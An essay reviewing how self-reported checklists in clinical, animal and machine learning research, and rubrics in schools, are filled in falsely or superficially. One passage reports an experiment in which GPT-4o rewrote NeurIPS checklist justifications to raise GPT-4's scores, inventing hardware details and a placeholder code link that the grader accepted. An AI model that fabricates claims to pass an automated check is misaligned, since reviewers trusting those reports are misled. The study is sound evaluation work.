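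Authors can also claim to have followed a whole guideline, and readers can check that claim against the paper itself. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* (Kousholt, Præstegaard and colleagues, 2023) examined a random sample of 250 papers from 2018 that had at least one author at a Danish university. In 18 papers, the researchers wrote that they had complied with ARRIVE, but none came near full compliance. Three papers included a completed checklist, but the checklists did not match the papers, and information on the animals' health or welfare had been marked "not relevant" or left out.

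By contrast, 242 of the 250 papers stated that the research complied with the law on animal experiments. Kousholt and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers report what journals insist on. That is plausible, but the two requirements are hardly comparable, because a single stock sentence satisfies the legal one, while ARRIVE requires dozens of particular facts.

The 60% in Leung and colleagues' sample counts whole items and the 40% or less at PLOS ONE counts subitems, so the difference does not show that veterinary researchers report better. Logullo, MacCarthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guideline checklists are not quality evaluation forms*, complain that some assessors score each item as yes or no, others allow partial credit, and others use a five-point scale. The threshold for calling a paper well reported may also be 70% in one study and 80% in another. Logullo and colleagues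 want the people who write guidelines to publish separate scoring forms, as the developers of TRIPOD, a guideline for medical prediction models, have done. Until then, comparisons within a single study are much safer than comparisons across studies.

### What authors said on the telephone

Only the people who ran a trial know how they assigned the patients, so Wu, Li and colleagues (2009) had trained interviewers telephone them for *Randomized trials published in some Chinese journals*. They selected 3,137 papers from a national database, covering 20 common diseases and published between 1994 and mid-2005, whose authors described the trials as randomised. After removing 83 papers that had appeared in several versions, they tried to reach authors for the remaining 3,054 and interviewed 2,235.

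A trial passed if its authors had taken the sequence of assignments from a random number table, a calculator or a computer. Tossing a coin in front of the patient did not count, although a fair coin is also unpredictable, so some failures were less serious than others. The 207 trials that passed were 9.3% of those whose authors gave an interview, or 6.8% of all 3,054 if trials whose authors refused or could not be found are counted as failures.

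The interviews suggest that the false statements came far more often from misunderstanding than from deceit. In 1,913 interviews (85.6%), the authors did not understand randomisation and believed that their method was sound. In another 115 (5.1%), they knew that the trial was not properly randomised and had called it randomised anyway. But Wu and colleagues classed a false claim as deliberate only if the author admitted having known that the method was wrong or that the staff had not kept to the sequence. Someone who has just described a bad method to a stranger has a good reason to plead ignorance, so 5.1% is better read as a minimum.

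For the 1,913, a checklist item such as "Was the trial randomised?" would have received a confident and sincere tick. An item asking for the method of randomisation might have helped, because an author may answer "by order of admission", which any competent reader would recognise as a mistake.

Specific descriptions can be wrong as well. In *Quality of randomized controlled trials of new generation antidepressants and antipsychotics*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2018) used the same database to find trials published between 2013 and 2016, and interviewed authors from 58 of them. Two researchers rated each trial's risk of bias from the published text and again after the interview, using an adapted version of a tool from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence.

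Using only the published text, two trained readers rated 16 of the 58 reports low-risk for how the researchers had generated the random sequence, because the researchers had mentioned a random number table or another acceptable method. After the interviews, 8 of these trials proved high-risk, 7 proved low-risk and 1 remained unclear. A description that satisfied the readers was therefore about as likely to be wrong as right. With only 16 reports, the true share of high-risk trials among such reports could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to three quarters.

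Other statements were just as unreliable. Eight reports contained some claim of blinding, but after speaking to the authors, Tong and colleagues rated four of those trials as high-risk. Across the whole sample, nine authors thought blinding meant not telling patients that they were in a study, or not telling them which pills they were taking. According to 40 reports, no patients had dropped out, but in 18 of those trials the authors had removed dropouts from the analysis. That can make a drug look better than it is, for example if the patients who left were the ones it made ill. Four authors said their randomised trials were really retrospective studies, which look back at treatments patients have already had.

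These figures may still make the literature look better than it is, because another 51 authors refused an interview and 29 could not be reached. Four of those who refused mistook the caller for someone from a ghostwriting company. One said they had looked up similar studies and made up the data. Only 10% of the papers whose authors refused had appeared in journals on a national list of core titles, compared with 36% of those whose authors agreed.

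We can't assume that these rates hold for medical trials in general, because both studies cover papers in Chinese, and Tong and colleagues looked only at psychiatric drugs. Tong and colleagues expect Chinese trials in international databases to be better, and they stress that misconduct occurs in many countries. Researchers also wrote these trial papers before language models could draft a methods section for them. A model can now write a plausible paragraph around the words "random number table" in seconds, without any information about how the clinic assigned its patients. Such detail was weak evidence when authors had to write it themselves, and it should count for less now.

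### Sound methods behind poor reports

Omitting a method from a report can also mislead, by making a trial look less sound than it was. None of the 58 reports in Tong and colleagues' sample discussed how the researchers had concealed upcoming assignments from the doctors enrolling patients. According to the researchers, 11 of the trials had concealed them adequately. After the interviews, ten trials received a low-risk rating for both the random sequence and its concealment. At most seven of these ten were among the 16 trials whose reports described the sequence satisfactorily, so at least three had a sound sequence that their reports did not adequately describe.

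The American cancer trials that Soares and colleagues examined are the extreme case, since all of them had concealed the assignments but most of the papers left this out. A reviewer who treated missing information as failure would have wrongly marked down more than half of the trials. Other methods were also under-reported. The researchers had analysed patients in their originally assigned groups in 83% of the trials but reported doing so in 69%. They had defined the outcomes and set acceptable error rates in advance in about three quarters of the trials, but only a tenth of the papers reported this. Drop-outs were the exception, appearing about as often in the papers as in the group's own statistical files. In the Chinese psychiatric trials, however, drop-outs were among the things that authors most often misreported.

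The meaning of a missing statement therefore depends on who left it out, as Handoll implied in her reply. In the Chinese sample, 32 reports gave too little information to judge the random sequence, and 20 of those trials turned out to be high-risk. In the American sample, every trial whose report did not mention concealment had achieved it.

This also affects what a journal gains by requiring a statement. A group like the American one will accurately report, with almost no extra effort, what it would otherwise have left out. Researchers who assigned patients badly will either admit it or make a false claim, depending on whether they understand the question and how much an admission would harm them.

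### When two records of a trial disagree

Telephoning authors is slow. In Tong and colleagues' study, a single successful interview took two to three days to arrange and complete. It is much quicker to compare a paper with the trial's entry in a public registry, where researchers are supposed to describe a study before it begins. In *Discordant Information on Blinding in Trial Registries and Published Research*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) compared the two sources for 1,340 trials taken from reviews of drug safety and found them inconsistent about blinding in 80.6% of trials. In a random sample of 98 other trials, 71.4% had inconsistencies about blinding.

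Much of the inconsistency in these numbers is missing information rather than contradiction, so they do not mean that four trials in five contradicted themselves. Zhang and colleagues compared the sources on the blinding of five groups of people (participants, clinicians, data collectors, outcome assessors and data analysts) and on whether the trial was open-label, meaning that it had no blinding at all. They counted a trial as inconsistent if the sources disagreed on any of these, if only one source named a group as blinded, or if neither source mentioned the group. For example, 79 papers mentioned blinded data analysts when the registry entry did not. For participants, clinicians and outcome assessors taken one at a time, the rate of inconsistency was lower but still high, at 36% to 40% in the main sample and roughly 24% to 31% in the random one.

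Even a real contradiction does not show which record is true. Suppose the registry entry lists blinded outcome assessors and the paper describes an open-label trial. The hospital may have been unable to spare a second radiologist, in which case the paper is right and the registry entry describes an abandoned plan. Or the assessors may have been blinded, and the paper may use "open-label" to mean only that the patients knew what they were taking. Agreement proves little either, since the same team usually supplies both records and can make the same mistake or tell the same lie in both.

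Sometimes the words in a method statement have no settled meaning. A verifier who ticks "double-blind", for example, has not recorded anything definite enough to be true or false. Most readers take the term to mean that two particular groups did not know who received which treatment. Lang and Stroup (2020), in *Who knew?*, collected evidence on which groups it refers to. In one survey, 91 physicians gave 17 different combinations of groups, and 25 textbooks contained 9 combinations. Of 83 published trials described as double-blind, 41 did not identify a single blinded group. Of 126 registered anaesthesia trials, 88 named different groups in the paper than in the registered protocol.

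Lang and Stroup would drop the term "double-blind" and have authors complete a table covering six groups, including the person who assigns patients to treatments and the statistician. For each group, authors would enter whether it was blinded, what information it lacked, how the researchers kept that information from it, and whether anyone found out. The table would make it much harder for honest authors to mislead readers by accident, and an investigator would know exactly what to ask the staff, though a dishonest author could falsify it as easily as any other form.

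### What interviews and protocols can establish

Interviews are good for exposing misunderstandings that a tick or a copied phrase would hide. When Tong and colleagues asked trial authors how they had generated the random sequence, some kept talking about which patients they had admitted to the trial, which suggested that they did not know what random assignment was.

Admissions also deserve more trust than reassurances. An author has little to gain by telling a stranger that the trial alternated between two drugs, whereas one who insists on a random number table is only repeating the method statement. The high-risk ratings of the 8 trials that moved from low-risk are therefore more reliable than the ratings of the 7 that stayed low-risk. Requesting documents is a simple way to test reassurances. Tong and colleagues asked the 22 authors who claimed to have a protocol for a copy, and none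 of them sent one.

The main weakness of the interviews is that they relied on memory. Most calls lasted five to eight minutes, often on a busy hospital line, and concerned work done some years earlier. Authors gave answers such as "I don't remember clearly, but I suppose so." The interviewers sometimes had to suggest possible answers, which makes it easy for somebody to pick the one that sounds correct. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the person they reached may not always have known how the staff carried out the randomisation, and that their interviewers, who were medical students, may sometimes have asked questions badly. Such errors could make a sound trial look unsound, or the reverse.

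Researchers write a protocol before the trial, so it doesn't depend on their memory, and they cannot change it to fit the results without leaving a second version. It shows what they intended and that they understood the method well enough to describe it, but it cannot show that a nurse kept the envelopes sealed. The American cancer trials' perfect record on concealment is therefore a finding only about how the trials were designed.

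Records made during a trial are more direct evidence of what researchers did. If a clinic has to phone a central office or log in to a website for each treatment assignment, the system can withhold the assignment until the patient has enrolled and record the time. An outsider could later compare that log with the patients' files. None of the researchers in Tong and colleagues' interviews reported using such a system.

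Checking the plan in advance may also help, because researchers can still change the work then. Builders prepare work method statements before dangerous jobs for the same reason. Wu and colleagues judged all the trials of drugs awaiting approval in their sample to be properly randomised. They attribute this to the Chinese drug regulator, which had to approve each trial's design before it began. Of the trials at small hospitals, nearly all of which lacked such oversight, 1.3% passed. The comparison is far from conclusive, because drug companies can afford better statisticians than small hospitals can, and the drug trials too passed on their authors' word.

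## Author checklists in machine learning research

Machine learning conferences mostly rely on forms that authors fill in about their own papers. Most of the field's experiments are computer programs that somebody else could run again, unlike a clinical trial, which nobody can rerun to find out whether the assessors knew who had received the drug. But reviewers seldom have the time or the computers to rerun the experiments.

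### How the NeurIPS checklist works

NeurIPS is a leading conference in machine learning, a field where conferences publish full, peer-reviewed papers as journals do elsewhere. Its 2024 author checklist has 15 questions, which *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reproduces in full. Authors state, for example, whether they report error bars (which show how much a result varies), describe the computers they used, and provide their code. They answer yes, no or not applicable and add a short justification, often a pointer to a section of the paper. Most of the questions are presence-based, but the one on whether the abstract's claims match the results is closer to absence-based.

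*Auxiliary Clues Aware's Geometry Problem Solving* (2026), an unrelated paper, still contains the current NeurIPS checklist instructions, which authors are supposed to delete. NeurIPS rejects papers without a checklist before review, and reviewers consider the answers as one factor when evaluating a paper. Authors can answer no if they give a good reason, such as that error bars would take too much computing, so they have less reason to lie.

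The 2024 guidelines were less consistent about this. They told reviewers not to penalise authors for admitting limitations, but warned that for experimental papers a no on reproducibility "will not be perceived well by the reviewers". In the current version, N/A can mean "not applicable" or "not available", so a reader cannot tell whether the authors ran no experiments or ran them without keeping records.

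### What the answers reveal

The checklist's first full year was 2019, when NeurIPS received 6,743 submissions. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that about 40% of authors said they had provided code. At least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those papers. Some of the remaining cases may be ones where reviewers overlooked a file or authors meant that they would release the code later. Even so, the rate of disagreement is high for something that takes a minute to check.

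In 87% of submissions, authors said they had clearly defined the measures or statistics they reported, but in 36% they marked error bars as not applicable. Only 9% of submissions were mainly theoretical, so many of those 36% probably contained experiments whose results could vary from run to run. An author who could do only one training run may feel that error bars don't apply, but the accurate answer in that case is "no".

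After the reviews, 34% of reviewers said the checklist answers had been useful for evaluating the submission. The share of final papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019, but NeurIPS also introduced a code-sharing policy in 2019, so the increase can't all be attributed to the checklist. Pineau and colleagues say they have no conclusive evidence that the checklist affected the quality of the work or the papers.

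*Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 checklists from four conferences in 2020 and 2021 on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Papers with more yes answers had higher acceptance rates. Across groups of papers with the same number of yes answers, that number accounted for about half of the variation in acceptance rates (r² = 0.53). It is a much weaker predictor of whether any single paper was accepted. On average, a yes to an item went with an acceptance rate only 0.9 percentage points above the overall rate.

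A team with plenty of time and money can probably write a better paper and also answer yes to more items, which would produce this correlation even if the checklist had no effect. Papers with a yes for every item did worse than average at all four conferences, by 3.3 to 9.9 percentage points, which suggests that reviewers weren't simply rewarding yes answers. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors answered yes to everything just to get past the form.

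To see whether the checklist had affected reporting, they compared the answers with an earlier manual check of 50 papers from 2018, before the checklist existed. Eight of ten items had become more common. The comparison probably exaggerates the improvement, because the later figures are what submitting authors claimed about their own papers, while the earlier ones come from people who read the papers. For example, authors claimed to provide code in 45.9% of submissions, but if their claims were true only as often as those at NeurIPS in 2019, the actual figure would be about 33%.

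A checklist could in principle change machine learning research more easily than animal research, because an author who notices missing error bars can sometimes rerun the program before the deadline. Finding out how often this happens would require a randomised trial like the one at PLOS ONE.

Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing the completed forms to make authors more accountable. EMNLP, a large NLP conference, did so in 2025 with a newer form of 23 questions. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) examined 73,922 answers from 3,214 accepted papers. In 6% of the checklists, the answer to a general question contradicted the answers to its sub-questions. Jinnath and Zhao also judged 44.9% of the explanations for "no" answers poor or in bad faith because they were very brief or empty. A brief explanation can be a good one, so the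 contradictions are stronger evidence of carelessness. Publishing the forms did not prevent careless answers, but it may have reduced them.

Jinnath and Zhao suggest a minimum word count for explanations. This would eliminate blank explanations but would do little to make them more truthful, now that language models can write the explanations.

### The 2024 Checklist Assistant

Before the 2024 NeurIPS deadline, Goldberg and colleagues offered authors a tool that compared their checklist with their paper. Authors used it voluntarily, and reviewers never saw the results. The tool processed 234 submissions of 184 distinct papers.

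For each question, the tool gave GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, the official guidelines, the author's answer and justification, and the text of the paper. GPT-4 looked for discrepancies, suggested improvements and gave a score of 1 for no issues, 0.5 for minor ones or 0 for critical ones. Authors saw "no significant concerns" for a 1 and "needs improvement" for anything lower. The tool could not read figures or follow links, and it used only the first 15,000 words of very long papers.

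GPT-4 marked every submission as needing improvement on at least 8 of the 15 questions, and more than half of them on 12 or more, so its warnings do little to distinguish careful papers from careless ones.

Even so, over 70% of the 63 authors who answered surveys both before and after using the tool found it useful, and 70% planned to revise their paper or checklist, although they had expected even more of it beforehand. In 35 survey responses, authors described specific changes. The most common was to the checklist itself, where 14 wanted to improve their justifications. Six wanted to add details about experiments, data or computing, and two wanted to correct a wrong answer. Inaccuracy was the most frequent complaint, from 20 of the 52 authors who described problems. In one case, GPT-4's feedback treated a thought experiment as a real one and included a request for more details of the set-up.

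In 40 cases, authors submitted the same paper twice. They had changed at least one justification in 39 of these, and more than half of the rewritten justifications were at least twice as long as before. GPT-4's verdicts changed as follows:

| What the author changed on a question | Verdict improved | Verdict got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Neither answer nor justification | 7% | 12% |
| The justification | 13% | 5% |
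| The answer | 15% | 2% |

The first row shows how unstable the verdicts were, though some authors may have changed their papers between submissions. With only 40 pairs, the differences between the rows are uncertain.

Goldberg and colleagues then tested whether better-sounding justifications alone could raise scores. They had another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, rewrite the justifications for all 234 papers without changing the papers themselves. GPT-4o read the tool's feedback, revised the text and tried again, for three rounds in total, the same limit real authors had. It then chose the highest-scoring version for each question. Because a version could have scored highest by chance, the researchers had GPT-4 score the chosen versions three more times. Average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions.

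Some of this gain may be legitimate, since a justification that points to the right page makes a checker's job easier. But when the researchers read the new justifications, they found a description of hardware that the paper never mentioned and a placeholder web address given as the location of the code. GPT-4 gave both full marks. It could not open the link, but it had the paper's text and could have noticed that the hardware was missing. In terms of the earlier model, GPT-4o had reduced c_say, the effort of writing a false claim, to almost zero, and v was evidently low for these claims.

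NeurIPS (2024) intended the tool to help authors, not to verify their answers for reviewers, so the attack tested a use that the conference had avoided. The result also applies only to GPT-4 with one set of instructions. A current AI agent (a language model that can operate a computer) could open the link and try to run the code, but no model can determine from the paper and the form alone which computers the authors used.

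### Later checks at conferences

NeurIPS is now testing how language models can help reviewers. In a 2026 experiment, reviewers work alone on some papers, talk freely with a model about others, and use the model with more structured guidance on the rest. The conference assigns these conditions at random, which it did not do in the 2024 experiment.

Another approach is to complete the checklist without asking the authors. *Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (2026) used a language model to fill in a reproducibility checklist for each of 168 papers, based on the text and any code or data files. This gives authors no checklist justifications to polish, but they can still write something false in the paper itself.

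Other conferences have added requirements. According to *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026), CVPR, a computer vision conference, introduced a compulsory form on computing resources for 2026. At AAAI, a general AI conference, the checklist assessment counts towards acceptance. Higher stakes give authors a reason to take the form seriously, but they also tempt authors to hide gaps rather than admit them if nobody checks the answers.

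### A signed record of the experiment

Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, argue that no self-reported checklist can close this gap, because a checklist "verifies intention, not execution". An author who made up a table of results can answer yes to every question, and the form will still agree with the paper when a model compares them. The quoted phrase slightly overstates what a checklist verifies, since a false yes does not verify the author's intentions either.

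Keita and Homan find similar weaknesses in other safeguards. Authors can edit their own experiment logs. In artefact evaluation, volunteers examine a paper's code and data, but they usually check whether the code runs, which does not show that it produced the published numbers.

Keita and Homan want conferences to require nonrepudiable results. In computer security, nonrepudiation means that people cannot later deny something they did, such as sending a message. Here, a tamper-evident record ties the published numbers to a particular run of a program, and the author cannot later alter or deny that record. The recording software must not change the computation or see the data. Someone other than the author must hold the key that signs the record, and anyone must be able to check the signature.

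Their own tool, K-Veritas, works in four steps:

1. The author adds a short command in front of the one that starts the experiment.
2. The tool saves what the program prints and measures the use of the processor, memory and graphics card every second.
3. At the end, it computes a digest of the whole record, a short code that changes if anyone edits the record.
4. An outside service signs the digest without seeing the results or the data.

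Let R be the record of what the tool observed, and let R* and σ* be the record and signature that an author presents. Keita and Homan require that

Pr[Verify(R*, σ*) = 1 and R* ≠ R] ≤ ε_sig + ε_hash

The two terms on the right are the probabilities of forging a signature and of finding two records with the same digest. Both are practically zero, so an author cannot pass off an altered record as the original.

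The formula guarantees that the record is authentic, but what the program printed may still be false. Suppose an author trains a real model, measures an accuracy of 91.2%, and has the program print 94.7%. The hardware activity would look right and the signature would be valid. Keita and Homan say that a convincing fake requires most of the work of real research, but this one needs only one extra line of code beyond the real work. The tool archives the source files, but a reviewer could find that line only by reading the code.

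Keita and Homan also acknowledge that the tool cannot detect a tampered operating system or experiments that the author runs without it, and that a signature does not make an experiment well designed. They cite a survey that found data leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. Data leakage happens when information from the test data gets into the training data and makes a model look better than it is. A signed record of such an experiment would be accurate but misleading, which is an example of means-ends decoupling.

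The extra work for authors would be small. Whoever runs the signing service would gain power over which results count as legitimate, a harder problem that Keita and Homan call serious. They propose several independent services, and expect the badge to go from optional to required in three to eight years. They have an interest in the proposal, since they built what they call its official implementation. Their main example, a run of about two and a half hours that trained a small language model, shows that the tool is practical but does not test it against someone determined to cheat.

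### What it takes to run the code again

Rerunning a paper's code can show that it doesn't produce the published numbers, but many papers come without working code. Keita and Homan cite a study of nearly 750 machine learning papers from four security conferences. Only 40% came with code or data, and 44% of those artefacts ran, so about 18% of all the papers had artefacts that ran. Introducing artefact evaluation committees had made no statistically significant difference to whether artefacts were available or worked.

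In *From Guidelines to Practice*, Momeni, Sajid and Kiesel (2026) observed 47 attempts to run methods from computational social science, such as sentiment analysis, after confirming that all of the methods worked. With the original documentation, 72.2% of attempts succeeded, compared with 84.2% for methods whose documentation followed a checklist and 90.0% for those that also came with a ready-made software environment. Although the programs were small, the average attempt took between 49 and 60 minutes.

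The differences in success and time could be due to chance. Errors caused by the code or its documentation became significantly rarer with the ready-made environment, but not with better documentation alone. Participants mainly showed that the code would run, which is easier than confirming a published result. Momeni and colleagues note that a full reproduction could cost millions of dollars for the largest language models.

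AI agents can take over some of this work. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, used them to check 36 accepted papers at STAI-X 2026. The conference would not publish a paper in its proceedings until its authors had resolved any problems. For each table or figure of results, each paper's authors filled in a checklist row with the command to run, the expected output and running time, and whether the code could reproduce the result fully, partly or not at all. An agent then inspected the code, ran it where feasible and compared the output with the paper. People reviewed every request before it went to the authors.

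Of 133 tables and figures, 48 passed the agent's check and 85 did not. In 68 of the 85 cases, the agents and reviewers saw no reason to ask the authors for anything. A check can fail for reasons beyond the authors' control, such as confidential data or an experiment too long for the conference to repeat. The other 17 cases and 3 that had passed led to 20 requests about problems such as missing code and discrepancies between the code and the paper. The reviewers eventually closed all 20 requests, although some results remained only partly verified.

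Each answer on this checklist, unlike those on the NeurIPS one, gives the verifier a way to test a claim. If an author wrongly states that a command produces a table, the agent can discover the error by running the command. The answers also affect how closely the agent looks. When Dong and colleagues repeated some of the audits with blank checklists, the agents examined different code and made different requests. An author might therefore avoid scrutiny by declaring a doubtful result only partly reproducible, though reviewers would still see the declaration.

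Rerunning code can produce false alarms too. Dong and colleagues describe a reproduction project at ICML 2026, another large conference, whose organisers withdrew a claim that a result was wrong. The two running times they had compared were in different units.

*Position* (2026) proposes an easier check, in which authors submit their logs, results and evaluation code, and reviewers rate how well these agree with the paper. To save time, a conference could assign one reviewer per paper to this task. Nobody would have to repeat the training, and the check should catch many honest mistakes. It would be less effective against fraud, because authors could edit the logs before submitting them.

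## Explicit criteria in schools, universities and clinical examinations

In the PLOS ONE trial, researchers received the checklist after their experiments were over, so it could change only what they wrote. Students usually see the marking criteria before they begin and can plan the whole piece of work to meet them. That may teach them what good work requires or just to supply whatever the criteria mention.

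In education, a rubric is usually a table with a row for each criterion and a description of the work at each level of quality. *Increased Explicitness of Assessment Criteria* (Balan and Jönsson, 2018) includes one from Swedish science lessons for 12- and 13-year-olds. In the row on arguments, the levels rise from arguing only one side, to giving one argument on each side, to giving several on both sides. A pupil can reach a higher level by adding arguments, whether or not they are good. The row on subject knowledge requires knowledge that is "relevant and correct", which only a marker who understands the science can judge.

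### The case against explicit criteria

In 2004 the psychologist Lin Norton warned that helping university students to concentrate on assessment criteria can lead them to take a strategic approach, attending to superficial aspects of an assignment, such as the number of references, instead of learning from it. She proposed keeping the criteria visible but turning them into "learning criteria" by designing the course so that students could meet them only by doing the learning. She described how she had rebuilt a counselling psychology module in this way over several years. Her evidence, which consisted of students' evaluations and examples of feedback on their work, illustrates the remedy but can't establish how common the problem was.

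Harry Torrance, a British education researcher, and his colleagues made a stronger claim based on a larger study, *The impact of different modes of assessment on achievement and progress* (Torrance, Colley et al., 2005). The study, partly funded by the vocational awarding body City & Guilds, examined whether the method of assessment makes a difference to students in the "learning and skills sector", which is roughly education and training after 16 outside universities. They found that clear criteria allowed tutors to coach students, let them practise and give them useful feedback, all of which raised achievement. But the same clarity encouraged instrumentalism, in which students treated the course as a means of collecting a qualification. Torrance and colleagues called this the most significant challenge for assessment in the sector.

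In *Assessment as Learning?* (2007), Torrance argued that assessment had come to dominate the experience of learning. He called the result criteria compliance, in which learning shrinks to meeting the stated criteria. A tutor who reads three drafts and says which criterion each one still misses may get a weak student through the course without improving the student's understanding much.

The 2005 study drew on case studies and what students and assessors reported. These are good evidence of how people approached their courses, but they can't reliably show what students would have learned under vaguer criteria. "Achievement" also meant success in the assessments, so if coaching can produce a pass, the higher pass rate could equally reflect more learning or better compliance.

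The Australian researcher Royce Sadler objected to written criteria on different grounds. In *Perils in the Meticulous Specification of Goals and Assessment Criteria* (2007), he complained that they break learning into "pea-sized bits to be swallowed one at a time". In *Indeterminacy in the Use of Preset Criteria for Assessment and Grading* (2009), he argued that no list of criteria could be good enough. In Balan and Jönsson's summary of the argument, people recognise quality before they can say what it consists of, and put criteria into words afterwards. However long the list, a teacher may still meet a plainly excellent essay that does not fit it. The judgements on each criterion may also fail to add up to the right overall judgement. An essay can earn respectable marks for structure, evidence and style and still contain no worthwhile ideas, while the best essay in the class can lose marks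 on two criteria.

Sadler's third objection is that criteria are supposed to be distinct from each other, but their meanings are vague and overlap. Balan and Jönsson answer with the example of wine. Experienced tasters all over the world understand each other when they discuss a wine's "balance", although martial arts teachers use the same word for something else. The word is arbitrary, but people who share the practice know what it refers to, which a beginner who has only learned the word does not.

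Sadler concluded that students should learn what quality is by judging many pieces of real work, and that assessors should let the relevant criteria emerge as they read. By 2014 he was calling the attempt to convey standards in words "fundamentally flawed". But if words can't tell students what the criteria are, it is hard to see how students could comply with them as efficiently as Torrance complained they do. Both Sadler and Torrance can be right if students comply with the literal wording, which is easy to grasp, and miss the quality the teacher had in mind when writing it.

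None of this shows that students learn more without a rubric. Even an incomplete list can help students who would otherwise have to guess. Defenders of explicit criteria also argue that making students guess is unfair, because those whose parents went to university are more likely to know the unwritten rules or to be confident enough to ask a lecturer about them.

### The reply from rubric researchers

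Panadero and Jonsson (2020), in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, examined the evidence behind 93 passages of criticism from 27 publications and found that, with a few exceptions, it was neither direct nor strong. Several critics relied on anecdotes or their own experience, and many assumed that teachers use rubrics only for grading, although teachers can also give them to students to help them improve a draft.

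Campbell and Bokhove, in *Revitalising rubrics*, summarise the replies theme by theme. On the narrowing of the curriculum, they accept that high-stakes assessment can lead to teaching to the test, but blame the stakes rather than the rubric. This distinction is fair and agrees with Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which the damage comes from the reward attached to the measured task. But it also weakens the defence of rubrics considerably, since many students first meet a rubric as the thing that will decide their grade. On criteria compliance, Campbell and Bokhove cite studies in which students used rubrics to understand what teachers expected and to monitor their own work. Some students surely do, but those studies cannot rule out that others, or the same students in a busier week, use the rubric to find out how little they can get away with.

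A 2011 study found that university markers tended to judge a piece of work as a whole and turn to the criteria afterwards. The review cites this finding against the critics, but it partly supports them. It matches Sadler's account of how experts judge, and it means that a completed rubric may be a poor record of how the marker reached the grade.

The evidence that explicit criteria harm students is weak, but researchers have not looked hard for harm. *Transparency in Assessment* (2019), a collection of papers on the subject, describes the research on negative effects as limited and mentions some signs that explicit criteria make students more interested in performing well than in learning. Balan and Jönsson list several mixed results from Panadero's experiments. Trainee teachers with rubrics relied less on strategies driven by anxiety and the wish to avoid failure, but in one study they also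 reported more stress during the task. Among psychology students, the habits that support learning declined.

### The 2023 meta-analysis

*Effects of Rubrics on Academic Performance, Self-Regulated Learning, and self-Efficacy* (Panadero, Jonsson and colleagues, 2023) is a meta-analysis that averages the results of 23 studies comparing students who had a rubric with students who did not. It reports effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely marks spread around the average.

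| Outcome | Studies | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | Range expected for a new study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance after the rubric | 21 | 0.57 | 0.31 to 0.83 | −0.56 to 1.70 |
| Improvement in performance | 12 | 0.38 | 0.02 to 0.75 | −0.75 to 1.51 |
| Self-regulated learning | 5 | 0.23 | −0.15 to 0.60 | −0.65 to 1.10 |
| Self-efficacy | 4 | 0.18 | 0.07 to 0.29 | 0.07 to 0.29 |

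Self-regulated learning means planning, monitoring and evaluating one's own work, and self-efficacy is a student's confidence that they can do it. If marks follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.57 would put the average student with a rubric above about 72% of the students without one.

The true average is probably smaller than 0.57. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when disappointing results stay unpublished. Correcting for moderate publication bias reduces the estimate to 0.45, and correcting for severe bias reduces it to 0.33. Panadero and colleagues prefer 0.45, partly because another test found no bias. The confidence interval printed beside 0.45 in their abstract, 0.312 to 0.831, is for the uncorrected estimate of 0.57.

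The last column of the table matters more to a teacher than the average does. It gives the range in which the effect found by a new study of the same kind would probably fall, and for performance that range runs from clear harm to a very large benefit. On these figures, even without correcting for bias, about one new study in six would find that students did worse with the rubric. Panadero and colleagues tested eleven possible explanations for the spread, including the students' age and the number of criteria, but none explained why the effects on performance differed. They conclude that researchers should ask under what circumstances rubrics work, rather than whether they work.

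The same researchers tried to answer that question in *Using rubrics for formative purposes* (Jonsson, Panadero and colleagues, 2025). They separated the more successful half of the results in the meta-analysis's 15 best studies from the rest, then read the descriptions of what had happened in class. In the successful studies, somebody usually explained what the rubric meant and how to use it. Students then produced work, received feedback or assessed themselves, and revised the work. In one of the failures, the teacher had only posted the rubric in an online forum.

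These practices are sensible, but they separate success from failure less well than Jonsson and colleagues suggest. In their table, three of the six less successful studies also included an explanation of the rubric, training in its use, feedback and a chance to revise. When such a combination succeeds, the rubric may not be the reason, because feedback and revision also help students who have no rubric.

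### Whether the tests could detect shallow work

Panadero and colleagues mention, almost in passing, that assessors also use rubrics to judge whether students have improved, "possibly reenforcing the effect even further". This is the central difficulty in the dispute with Torrance. Criteria compliance is supposed to raise marks on the listed criteria, so researchers who score the work on those criteria will count compliance as success.

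Suppose an essay's use of evidence and its original thought are each worth 10 points, but the rubric lists only the use of evidence. A class without the rubric averages 5 for each. A class with the rubric spends more time on evidence and averages 7 for evidence and 3 for original thought. Its essays are no better overall, but a researcher who scores both classes with the rubric finds a gain of 2 points. If the standard deviation is 4 points, that is an effect size of 0.5, close to the average in the meta-analysis.

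There is no evidence that this happened in the 21 studies, but the pattern of results gives some reason to wonder. Of the seven studies Jonsson and colleagues count as fully successful, four concerned writing in language classes. The others had students construct multiple-choice tests, take part in online discussions or analyse landscapes. In all seven, the rubric could describe most of what a good performance looked like. The largest effects, from 0.92 to 1.62, came from high-school students revising a first draft.

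Results were much weaker when marks depended more on subject knowledge. In a study that tested engineering students on what they had learned about structures, six of the eight effects were between 0 and 0.11, but the other two were 0.38 and 0.74. Two studies of science writing in schools found effects just below zero. Jonsson and colleagues point out that the rubrics in those two studies covered the structure of an answer, not its content. In one of them, ten-year-olds had to explain whether sugar dissolves faster as cubes or as loose crystals, and the criteria were science words, completeness, the number of details and whether the answer made sense. Telling children to add details doesn't help them if they don't know why loose crystals dissolve faster.

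This result is awkward for the critics too. "Science words" and "number of details" are about the easiest criteria to meet without understanding, so if children took every chance to comply superficially, their marks should have risen, but the marks did not rise. Ten-year-olds may be too young to do this well, or may have had too little at stake to try.

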